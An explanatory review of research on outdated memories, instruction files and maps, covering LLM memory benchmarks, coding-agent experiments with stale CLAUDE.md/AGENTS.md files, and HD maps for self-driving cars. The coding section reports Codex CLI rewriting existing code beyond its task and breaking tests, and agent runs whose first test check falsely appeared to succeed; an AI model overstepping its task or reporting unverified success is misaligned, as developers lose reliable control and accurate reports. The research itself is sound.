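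For each of the 74 questions, the main experiment replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version, which kept the number of statements at four. The instructions included the rule that statements with higher numbers replace those with lower numbers.

| Model | Current and three unrelated statements | Current, outdated and two unrelated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
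| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B got 41 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen3-14B got nine wrong. Neither model corrected any of its earlier errors, so even Qwen3-14B's nine new errors are statistically significant under the McNemar test for paired results (p = 0.004). In all 50 new errors, the model answered with the outdated value. Since nothing else in the prompt changed, this is strong evidence that the outdated statement caused the errors.

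It is weaker evidence about how much damage outdated memories do in general. Both models are small and come from the same family, and the researchers had used the same 74 questions to develop the prompt. The outdated values also tend to match common knowledge. In one question, the current statement gives Harare as the capital of France and the outdated one gives Paris. A model may answer "Paris" because that statement is older or because it agrees with the model's training. Wallat and colleagues also report that models often behave inconsistently when a supplied text contradicts what they learned.

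Training can't fully explain the effect, because the models did answer "Harare" when they saw only that statement, but it probably makes the effect larger. In StaleBench, where the changes are real, Qwen2.5 14B still answered 92.5% to 97.0% of the questions correctly when its prompt included one outdated sentence and the year of each sentence. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ. For a better check, Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order, so that Paris is the newer value, or using unfamiliar names. A tester who wants to predict errors in a real assistant should do at least one of these.

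### Letting code choose the newest version

If the newest statement always takes precedence, code can choose it instead of a language model. In *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026), the model extracts the statements that match the question, together with their numbers, and a line of Python picks the one with the highest number, which is the newest.

On FactConsolidation questions that need a single fact, this method scored 78.0% with GPT-4o-mini and 94.8% with GPT-4o. The paper cites much lower published scores for other systems, with 54% for the best, 48% for plain word matching, 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep. On questions that need a chain of facts, the new method scored 30.2% with GPT-4o-mini and 51.5% with GPT-4o, while no earlier system had passed 7%.

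Systems with different models and retrievers are hard to compare, so Reddy and Challaram also ran a more controlled test. With GPT-4o-mini answering from the same retrieved text in both versions, their method beat an ordinary prompt by 10.8 points on average. The advantage grew from 8 points on the shortest list to 21 on the longest. But Reddy and Challaram note that the two versions also differed in their prompts, output formats and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, so the gain can't be credited to the line of Python.

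Most of the benefit seems to come from the extraction step, probably because a model that has to list the matching statements first is less likely to overlook one. A later test kept the extraction set-up the same and changed only the final choice, which added 2.0 points on average and nothing on the longest list. A developer could therefore probably get most of the benefit without the line of Python, by having the model list the matching statements before it answers.

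The rule also works only for questions about the present. In a small check on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, Reddy and Challaram used dates in place of serial numbers. Their method scored 57.8% and the language model's own judgement 64.4%. The gap is only three answers out of 45, but the method showed no sign of the large advantage it had on FactConsolidation.

More fundamentally, the newest statement may be wrong. *MemTxn* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agent memory but warns that the rule applies a convention about dates and does not establish what is true. Sometimes the order of the statements is also unknown. *MoM* (2026) describes a test with 140 cases in which two reports place the same object in different locations, and nothing indicates which report is later or more reliable. The sensible response is to report the conflict until someone checks the location. Graphiti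 kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of the cases, and its answers matched the location confirmed later exactly half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

Cases like these are worth adding to any memory test, with "the reports disagree" as the right answer. A rule that picks the newest statement also needs two statements about the same fact to compare. It can't catch a change that a message only implies, as in Chao and colleagues' example of the cyclist who breaks a leg.

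## Testing whether an assistant notices that a memory no longer holds

A user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work and later mention breaking a leg playing basketball. Neither message is wrong, and they don't contradict each other. Because the second isn't about commuting, the memory system has no obvious reason to change what it stored from the first, and the assistant may still suggest a cycling route to the office.

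STALE, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues, has 400 cases of this kind, which they call implicit conflicts.

### What counts as an implicit conflict

Let the old message support a belief v about some attribute of the user, such as how they get to work. A new message m creates an implicit conflict if it meets two conditions:

- Given ordinary knowledge of the world, K, the new message makes the belief false. In symbols, m ⊨_K ¬v.
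- No message since the old one, including m itself, denies the belief, corrects it or calls it out of date.

The second condition rules out messages such as "I no longer cycle", which a system could catch from the wording alone.

In half of the cases, which the paper calls Type I, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, Type II, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who commutes by bicycle later mentions a leg injury. No message connects the two, so the assistant has to know that a leg injury can prevent cycling.

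For each case, one language model invented a person and an old message on one of 104 topics, such as pets, debts or bedtime. Another wrote the new message and checked the pair against the conditions. At least one member of the research team then reviewed the case. Reviewers edited unclear messages and moved cases filed under the wrong type. They rejected a case if the new message was too weak, stated the change too openly, or was only loosely connected to the old belief.

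Software turned each message into a short chat and placed the two chats among 48 unrelated ones, for an average history of about 152,000 tokens. It also set the dates so that the change still mattered when the question was asked, since a broken leg is no longer a reason to avoid cycling a year later. A filter removed any unrelated chat that might hint at the change. Removing these chats makes errors easier to explain but probably also makes the test harder than ordinary use, because someone with a broken leg is likely to mention it more than once.

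Each case has three questions, and the model answers each one in a separate run so that one question can't reveal the answer to another.

| Question | Example for the cyclist | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question (state resolution) | Does the user still cycle to work? | The answer recognizes that this may have changed |
| False premise (premise resistance) | Since the user cycles to work every day, which new route could they try tomorrow? | The answer rejects the premise or takes the injury into account |
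| Plan (implicit policy adaptation) | I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. How should I get there? | The plan suits someone with a broken leg |

### Results by model, question and type of conflict

The table gives the share of answers that passed, with Type I before Type II.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Plan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
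| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% / 25% | 1.5% / 1.5% | 42% / 23.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |

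Four other models (GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax-M2.5) scored between 2.6% and 14.6% overall. The last three rows are memory systems that all used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, so it is fairer to compare them with that model's 8.7% than with Gemini's score. Only LightMem scored above 8.7%.

The most striking results came from false-premise questions, which take the old belief for granted. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed only 30% of the Type I changes on these questions, though it recognized 92% when asked about them directly. It could evidently work out most of the changes, but it didn't check for them when asked to do something else. Some of these failures may be harmless. One of the paper's examples asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, which the user could still use once their leg has healed.

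Type II conflicts were harder for nearly every system. LightMem's records suggest why a memory system may help so little. When a new message arrived, the old message it conflicted with was among the three most similar stored entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store. When the user later asked for a plan, the search returned the new evidence 67.8% of the time, but even in those cases 78.6% of the plans failed.

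### CUPMEM: deciding when the message arrives

Chao and colleagues built a memory system, CUPMEM, that looks for outdated beliefs as soon as a new message arrives. It sorts what it knows about the user into ten areas, such as health, work, and routine and transport. In the cycling case it would work like this:

1. After the chat about basketball, a language model extracts the change, "the user has a broken leg", and files it under health.
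2. The model predicts which other areas the change could affect, and routine and transport is one of them.
3. For each old entry in those areas, the model decides whether to keep it, replace it, mark it as stale, or mark the current state as unknown. The cycling entry becomes stale but stays in the archive.
4. When a question arrives, the model lists what the question assumes and checks each assumption against these labels. It then answers only from entries that are still active.

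With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMEM passed 91% and 89% of the direct questions and 78% and 75% of the false-premise questions. Only 32% and 43% of its plans passed, the least encouraging result because planning is closest to what people use an assistant for. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per history, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

Some of the gain probably comes from how closely CUPMEM's design fits the test. The fourth step checks for false premises, and one of the three questions always contains a false premise. Chao and colleagues set the list of areas without using the benchmark's cases, but they describe CUPMEM as a prototype for this task rather than a general-purpose memory.

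The weak planning seems to be partly due to GPT-4o-mini. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 Type II cases, and 75% of its plans passed. CUPMEM scored 80.6% overall, compared with 33.3% for a memory that kept everything, but it used about nine times as many tokens. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones because *TRACE* rewrote the cases so that an agent leaves a team and returns to find that things have changed.

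### Checking the draft instead of the memory

In a later run on all 400 original cases, described in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 answer from a small selection of retrieved messages, and it scored 39.5%. They then added StateAuditor, a program that checks each draft answer before the user sees it.

Listing the claims in a draft and comparing them with the memory works badly for plans, because a plan can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. For example, "Leave at 7:40 so you have time to shower at the office" assumes a bicycle ride but doesn't mention one. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in every draft that answered a false-premise question, but in only 38% of the plans.

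StateAuditor also works in the other direction, listing what has changed about the user and checking whether the draft fits each change. This raised the score to 73.6%. An earlier version had already achieved most of that gain, scoring 68.6%. The newer version also requires one quotation for the old state and one for the new, and ordinary code confirms that both appear in the memory in the right order. Scores for plans rose from 63.5% to 80.5% on Type I and from 49.0% to 75.5% on Type II. The check added about five seconds to an answer.

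StateAuditor scored 73.6%, compared with 68.0% for CUPMEM and 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the history without a memory system. The three results come from different language models, so they don't show which method is best.

### What the 95.8% agreement covers

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers in the STALE paper. It received the old message, the new message and an explanation of why the old one no longer holds. To check its verdicts, Chao and colleagues labeled 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 by hand. The verdicts matched 95.8% of those labels.

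The judge passed 2 of the 133 answers that people had failed, and failed 8 of the 107 that people had passed. Seven of those eight were plans, out of 42 plans that people had passed. If the judge rejects good plans at that rate throughout the benchmark, correcting for it would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Type II plans from 55% to 55/(1 − 7/42), or 66%. The sample is small, but the plan scores are probably too low.

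A judge might also favor models from its own family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions. The agreement was nearly the same for both models (96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.0% for GPT-5.4), so judging bias can't explain much of the 40-point gap between them.

A more serious limitation is that the people used the same scoring rules as the judge, and these rules assume that the old belief is false. The 95.8% shows that the judge applies the rules well, but not that the rules are right about what has changed.

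### Is the old belief really false?

The paper illustrates Type II with a user who says they have gotten used to the pace of life in Portland. Later the user mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot and says relentless dry heat drove it indoors. According to the paper, the user no longer lives in Portland.

I think this is too strong. Bark scorpions live in the deserts of the American Southwest, so the user is probably in a desert, but they could be there on holiday or for a month's work. Suppose that, before the message, there was a 3% chance that the user had moved to the desert and a 1% chance that they were visiting. If people in both situations are equally likely to mention a scorpion, the chance that the user has moved is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If visits are as likely as moves, it is 50%. The formal definition requires the new message to make the old belief false, but this message only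 makes it doubtful.

Other cases give much stronger evidence that a memory no longer holds. A user who usually sees friends on two evenings a week starts working night shifts and is usually free on only one. Another user, who once sealed windows against coastal damp, is now sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering system for agaves. That user could be visiting, but people mostly look after their own yards, so they have probably moved. The broken leg, however, almost certainly rules out cycling tomorrow without making the memory obsolete. "The user commutes by bicycle" may well be true again in three months, so deleting it would be a mistake.

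People may also disagree about what a good answer is. Sun and He had two people independently judge answers to 100 of the questions without knowing which system had written them. Their agreement was 0.126, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement can be this low partly because one verdict is much more common than the other, and both people still preferred the same system. Still, theLow figure is a good reason to have several people label each implied change separately and to keep their votes. Cases on which nine out of ten people agree can test whether a system acts on the change, and cases that split them evenly are better for testing whether it expresses doubt.

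In STALE, an answer to the direct question passes if it recognizes that the old belief may be out of date. A plan must follow the new state and fails if it is too vague, so a plan that covers both possibilities might fail. Every case is labelled as containing a real change, so an assistant that always replied "that may have changed" would pass all the direct questions. A tester can prevent this by adding similar messages that change nothing, such as one about a scorpion found on the third day of a holiday or one about a brother's broken leg.

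### When the assistant should ask

If an inference is only probable, the right response depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let q be the probability that the old belief no longer holds. Let A be the loss from relying on it when it is false, B the loss from dropping it when it is still true, and c the loss from asking. The expected loss is qA for relying on the belief and (1 − q)B for dropping it, so asking makes sense when c is lower than both.

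In the scorpion example, take q = 0.75, A = B = 10 and c = 1. The expected loss is 7.5 for relying on Portland, 2.5 for assuming a move and 1 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If q were 0.95, the expected loss from assuming a move would fall to 0.5, and the assistant should not ask. But if the user wants medicine delivered and the loss from wrongly assuming a move is 50, the expected loss from that assumption is 2.5 even at q = 0.95, so the assistant should confirm the address.

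Often the assistant can help first and ask afterwards. It might recommend a taxi to the office and add that it can plan a cycling route if the leg has healed. StateAuditor does this when the memory neither supports nor contradicts something the answer depends on. When Sun and He tested the full version on cases without any conflict, it rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add a question. Language models that reviewed a sample of these rewrites rated 56% to 94% of the questions unnecessary and 10% to 42% intrusive. A version that corrects clear errors but never asks questions rewrote 3% of the answers in the same cases and scored 72.3% on STALE, only 1.3 points lower than the full version. It seems better to leave the questions out by default and add them where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

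The evidence check in StateAuditor can't determine how certain a change is. When Sun and He gave it 290 pairs of statements in which the newer one did not replace the older, it accepted all 290, because the quotations were real and in the right order. TRACE addresses this more directly by listing later events that might affect a memory, then having a language model decide whether each event invalidates it.

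Most memory systems seem far from able to recognize that a once-valid answer has become uncertain, or to carry a change through to other facts. *MEME*, a benchmark with 100 controlled episodes, tests both. Six systems averaged 1.4% on the first task and 2.9% on the second.

### PACMI: following what depends on what

An assistant could avoid some of this guesswork by recording why it believes something. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store memories with links that show which depend on which others. For example, "the user lives in Sydney" might support "the user commutes by ferry", which might have led the assistant to recommend a monthly ferry pass.

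When the user moves to San Francisco, PACMI marks the Sydney memory as superseded. It then follows the links and marks the ferry commute as needing verification and the recommendation as historical only. All three stay in the store with their original text. The search ranks active memories higher and superseded ones lower for questions about the present, and does the reverse for questions about the past. Before answering, a language model checks whether the question is based on a superseded memory. If it is, the prompt for the answer includes both the old and the current fact.

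Wang and colleagues used 100 invented cases to test whether an assistant notices that a memory no longer holds. Each case had six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. They also measured stale reuse, the share of all answers that treat a directly replaced memory as current.

| Method | Question about the present | False premise | Question about the past | All questions | Stale reuse |
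|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% | 10% |
| Rewriting old memories | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% | 2.7% |
| Simplified CUPMEM | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% | 3.3% |
| Linked notes, after A-MEM | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% | 0.3% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The last two methods, linked notes and PACMI, have nearly the same stale reuse, but linked notes got 29 false-premise questions wrong and PACMI got three. An answer can avoid using the old fact and still fail to tell the user that the fact has changed, so tests should report accuracy alongside stale reuse.

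The questions about the past show that rewriting a memory can lose information. In one case, the system changed "accountant" to "data scientist" and could no longer name the user's previous job. Murshed's results favored overwriting, but the test questions covered only the present. If users may ask about the past, it is safer to mark old versions as outdated than to delete them.

Following the links contributes little to PACMI's high score. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Without the premise check, errors on the false-premise questions alone rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Each case has only six memories and the search returns five entries, so the model usually sees the new evidence whatever the labels are. Links may matter more in a store with thousands of memories, but this test can't show that. The language model that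 judged the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote them, and Wang and colleagues did not compare its judgments with people's.

The benchmark also supplies the links between memories, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself. It counts every memory that depends on a replaced one as affected, so a system isn't penalized for distrusting all of them. In practice, some of those memories would still be true. For example, a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco may keep the same job and work remotely. A tester should include memories like that and count how often the system wrongly discards them.

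## Testing coding agents with outdated instruction files

A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project. Developers therefore keep an instruction file alongside the code, and the agent's software loads it each time. Anthropic's Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex CLI loads AGENTS.md. A typical file lists the project's main folders, its build and test commands, and the team's coding conventions.

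Instruction files can go out of date. Xu and Wu give two examples from 2026. The software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for web interfaces, but for 13 days one of its files for agents still described the dashboard as React 18 and advised against React 19 patterns. In the Codex CLI project, an instruction to update a document stayed in AGENTS.md for 24 days after the document was deleted. These two kinds of outdated instruction need different tests, because an agent that tries to open a deleted document gets an error message, while one that follows an outdated convention may never get one.

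### How often the files are out of date

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Only 217 of the repositories had any AI configuration files, and 73.8% of those files had never changed after the first commit. The files include tool settings and saved commands as well as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. An unedited file isn't necessarily wrong, especially as the histories cover only about 14 months. Public projects may edit their files more often. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, report that 38% of the instruction files in their public sample had never changed, although they followed the median file for only 67 days.

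A more direct measure is whether the things a file mentions still exist. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) checked 356 public repositories with DOCER, a tool that Treude and two other researchers had built to check references in README files. DOCER picks out anything in the current instruction file that looks like the name of a function, file or other code element. It then searches for each name in the current code and in the code from when the instruction file first appeared. A name counts as stale if it is in the older code but not in the current code.

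By this test, 230 of 18,048 references were stale (1.3%), and 82 of the repositories (23.0%) had at least one. Some of these were false alarms, because DOCER also matches ordinary English words. One researcher inspected 50 flagged references and judged 32 to be genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. At least half of the 82 repositories had a single flagged reference, so the share with a genuine one is probably between 15% and 20%. The check also misses references that developers added in later edits, so the true share may be higher.

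Estimates for file paths vary much more. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, examined 452 of the most popular public repositories, of which 220 had an instruction file. In the median file that named any paths, his script could not find 22% of them. The figure fell to 9.5% after he excluded bare file names, which the script had looked for in only two places, and folders that a build normally creates. Instruction files did not have more unresolved paths when their repositories had received more commits since the files were last updated.

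Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 path claims in 3,602 files and failed to find 5.3% of the paths. After manually reviewing 180 of the missing ones, they judged 42% to be real errors, which puts the true error rate at about 2.2%. Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from this manual review and from what each script counted as a path. Of the real errors, 44% were stale claims that had once been correct, and the rest had been wrong from the start, such as references to folders that were planned but never created.

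These results suggest that a checker will raise few false alarms if it uses the project's history to flag only paths that existed when someone wrote the claim and have since disappeared. Of 32 such paths sampled, 30 were real errors, compared with only 31% of the missing paths that had never existed. The checker will miss lines that were wrong from the beginning. The best time to run it is when someone moves code. Developers had fixed 61% of the stale paths, mostly in the same commit that moved the code, and the stale paths that remained had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

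This kind of checker cannot find an outdated convention. If the file contains the line "Use print() for progress messages" and the team has since switched to logging, the checker finds nothing missing, because print still exists in Python.

### Conflicting conventions in 40 projects

Xu and Wu tested what agents do with such a line. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The instruction file specified one set of conventions, and the existing code consistently used another. To write the feature, the agent had to choose between the two on four or five matters from a list of 16, such as how to report progress and how to store amounts of money. Each conflict appeared in both directions across the projects. For example, some files specified print where the code used logging, and others the reverse, so a model's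 own preference for logging could not explain the overall result.

Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project four times, twice as it was and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. This made 320 runs in total. The added sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

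| | Claude Code | Claude Code, with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Both agents mostly followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it less than half the time. With the sentence, 91.4% of the choices matched the code.

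Claude Code usually detected the conflict and followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed the modules that still used logging and described them as going against CLAUDE.md, treating the code as wrong rather than the file. The reply is still useful because a developer who reads it can correct the file. Codex CLI gave its users almost no such warning.

Codex CLI also did more damage. In a quarter of its runs without the sentence, it changed existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored each project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of these 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced named constants with plain text values, so the original tests could no longer import the constants. Restoring the tests matters because an agent that changes how a module works may also change the module's tests to match.

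Because the sentence both gives the code precedence and asks for a report, the experiment can't show whether the request for a report alone would have stopped the rewrites. Every project also contained a conflict between the instruction file and the code. Adding projects in which they agree would show whether the sentence makes agents ignore correct instructions or report conflicts that don't exist.

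### Whether instructions outrank code

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how each text reaches the model. Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message, under an instruction to follow it exactly. The model sees the project's code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. AI companies train models to give user messages priority over tool output, since otherwise anyone could take control of an agent by hiding a command in a web page. The same training would give an outdated line in CLAUDE.md priority over the code it once described.

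Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The sentence changed only which source should take precedence, and that reversed the outcome. Claude Code's stern heading can't be the main cause, because Codex CLI adds no such text and followed the file even more often. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of 12 models on 256 rules, also found that models follow rules in system prompts, project files and user instructions more reliably than rules in descriptions of tools and skills. That is only indirect support, because a tool's description is different from its output.

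An earlier experiment suggests another possible cause. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when it required worse practice, such as dividing money as floating-point numbers. The researchers then compared three conditions, with ten trials each, by counting how often the agents chose the better practice.

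| What the agent had | Decisions that followed the better practice |
|---|---|
| Good code and a standard that agreed with it | 100% |
| Good code and no standard | 33% |
| Good code and a standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

The middle row is hard to reconcile with the ranking explanation. With no standard, nothing outranked the code, but the agents still copied its convention only a third of the time. Existing code seems to be a weak guide even without a competing standard, perhaps because it shows what an earlier programmer did without stating that others should do the same. The sentence in the later experiment may have worked because it stated that rule, whatever its rank. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed the standard because of its authority, its prose form or the order in which they read the material.

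A tester could separate these explanations by comparing the effect of the outdated line in CLAUDE.md with the effect of the same words in an ordinary document that the agent opens while it works. Moving the line to the ordinary document should remove much of its influence if rank is the cause, but not if the agent responds mainly to a clearly worded rule. The sentence is useful to developers either way, since it worked with both agents.

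Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated conventions file is better than leaving it in place. Their results support this for the contested conventions, but 33% is still far from 100%, and a real file will usually also contain correct lines. Without those lines, an agent may guess. When the researchers withheld every fact that a task required, the agents reported being stuck in only 17 of 46 trials. The rate ranged from eight out of eight with Claude Opus to none with Codex CLI.

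### When the file is right and the code is old

When an instruction file and the code disagree, either one may be out of date. For example, a team may have written in the file that it will stop using a library, while most of the code still uses it. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which others, or which may use a certain library, against the code. They confirmed that 33 (18%) were already broken on the day someone wrote them. In 26 of those 33, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file.

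One file, for example, forbids imports of MUI, a library of interface components, and says the team is "actively removing" it. The number of MUI imports in the project fell from 132 when someone wrote the rule to 74 when the researchers last checked. An agent given the sentence from the 320-run experiment might well follow the existing code and add another.

Without the sentence, agents would probably get this right. In the first experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, the written standard described a better practice than the one in the code, and the agents followed the standard every time. Nobody has tested how often the sentence would make agents copy code that is waiting to be replaced. Xu and Wu covered only projects in which the file is outdated, and Ghimire and Damian list an experiment on rules that the code already breaks as future work.

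When the file is outdated, the sentence raises the share of right choices from 4.2% to 91.4%, a gain of 87 points. If agents responded the same way when the file is right, the share would fall from 90.1% to 8.6% at best, a loss of at least 81 points. Because the gain and loss would be similar, the sentence would help overall only if the file were outdated in roughly half of all conflicts or more.

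That may well be true for coding conventions, but it probably isn't for dependency rules, since 33 were broken from the start and only four held at first and were broken later. Not all of the 33 describe a migration, and some may be mistakes. But a developer whose instruction file contains such rules should be wary of adding the sentence unchanged.

A safer approach is to write the exception into the rule. "New code must not import MUI; the 74 existing imports are awaiting replacement" matches the current code, so an agent would not have to choose between the two. This follows Ghimire and Damian's advice to mark rules that are goals rather than facts, although they did not test how doing so affects agents.

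### Commands and paths that no longer exist

Unlike an outdated convention, an outdated path is an error that an agent can detect by checking the project itself. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real lines from instruction files in active public projects: a command for running a group of tests, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. Each line was correct until someone moved a file or folder, and each remained through between 2 and 13 later edits of the instruction file.

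The researchers planted 22 small bugs and had Claude Code fix them using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ran each task five to seven times per model for each version of the line (stale, corrected and removed), for a total of 732 runs. The last two columns give the typical number of tool calls per run, counting each command, search or edit as one call.

| Line | Version | Runs that used the old path | Runs that fixed the bug | Tool calls, Sonnet | Tool calls, Haiku |
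|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | Stale | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 5.8 | 18.2 |
| | Removed | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| Code location | Stale | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| | Removed | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Procedure | Stale | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
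| | Removed | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

A test that recorded only whether the agent fixed the bug would have shown no harm. With the stale test command, Sonnet needed only about two more calls than with the corrected one, an increase of about a third. This result is tentative because it was one of many comparisons and is not significant after correcting for their number. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

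Whether an agent used a stale line depended mostly on the task. Every fix ends with a test run, so the test command came up nearly every time. The procedure mattered most when the bug report was vague. Haiku went to the old folder in all 20 runs when the report mentioned only the general area of the problem, but in only 4 of 20 when it named the faulty function. Sonnet went there in 12 of 20 runs even when the report gave the right location. No task required the code location line, so the zeros for that line show only that an irrelevant line did no harm. Maintainers with little time should therefore start by checking the commands that every task uses.

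Removing a stale line was less effective than correcting it. In a quarter of the procedure runs without the line, the agents guessed the old folder from the code's structure. With the test command removed, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, so its runs were no shorter than with the stale command. By the break-even share, the stale command was no worse than having no command, so a tester who counted only tool calls would never recommend deleting it.

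The most worrying result, which tool calls don't show, is that in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix tested nothing. The old test folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents usually passed its output to a small program that displays only the first or last few lines, and the system then reported that program's success instead of the test program's failure. The agents went on to run real tests in nearly all of those 19 runs, but on a harder task an agent might stop at the apparent success.

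Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 reached the right place later, typically two calls after the first attempt and mostly by searching the project. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the outdated path, and none suggested correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so an agent in the next session would face the same problem. The agents had been asked only to fix a bug, and Haiku sometimes wrote that it had left other outdated lines alone because they were outside the task.

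Mehtiyev and colleagues propose several safeguards but tested none of them. The agent's software could warn about missing paths when it loads the instruction file, and an agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure. A shell setting makes a failed command count as failed even when another program trims its output, but it doesn't help if the agent has hidden the error message. Agents could also propose a correction to the file in their final reply. Asking them to do so may be enough, since both agents in the 320-run experiment reported the conflicts they found in every run where they were asked to.

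## Testing driving systems with outdated road maps

A self-driving car has much less time to recover from outdated information than a coding agent, which can usually find a moved folder by searching the project with a few commands. At 50 km/h, it covers almost 14 metres every second, so if its map shows a lane that the city has since removed, the car has to detect the change and choose another path within a few seconds.

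### What a high-definition map holds

Several driving functions use high-definition (HD) maps, which describe roads in far more detail than a navigation app does. The maps that Lambert and Hays (2021) published with *Trust, but Verify* record the left and right edges of every lane as three-dimensional lines, the colour and pattern of the lane markings, and which lanes lead into which. They also show crosswalks, the area where a car can physically drive, and the height of the ground every 30 centimetres.

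| Function | What the map supplies | What could go wrong if it is outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the car's position | Lines and landmarks to match with sensor readings | The car places itself half a lane to the left |
| Planning a path | Legal lanes and the connections between them | The path crosses a new solid line |
| Obeying traffic rules | Crosswalks, signals and lane types | The car doesn't slow down for a new crosswalk |
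| Predicting other traffic | The lanes that other drivers will probably follow | The car expects a van to turn where the turning lane has gone |

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mind the map!* that some methods for predicting traffic need a map as input, and they cite a 10% drop in performance for one common method without an informative map. A tester can't remove the map from such a system to run a true no-store control, and has to substitute a map that the car builds from its own sensors.

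A driving system should be tested separately on whether it can tell that a map is outdated and on how well it performs with that map. It might draw the lanes correctly from its camera images without ever flagging the map, or it might flag the map at once but have no other way to find the lanes.

### Real changes and edited maps

Lambert and Hays, then at the self-driving company Argo AI, built the first public data set for the detection test. They searched thousands of hours of recordings that the company's cars had made in six US cities over more than nine months. The data set has 1,043 recordings of about 54 seconds each, and more than 200 show a road that no longer matches the car's onboard map. Three groups of reviewers in turn identified, confirmed and described each change.

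The changes in this test are all permanent and concern lanes or crosswalks. Lambert and Hays left out temporary changes, such as lanes closed by cones, because they expect the car's object detection to handle them. Temporary changes are much more common in cities, but a good score doesn't show that a car can cope with roadworks.

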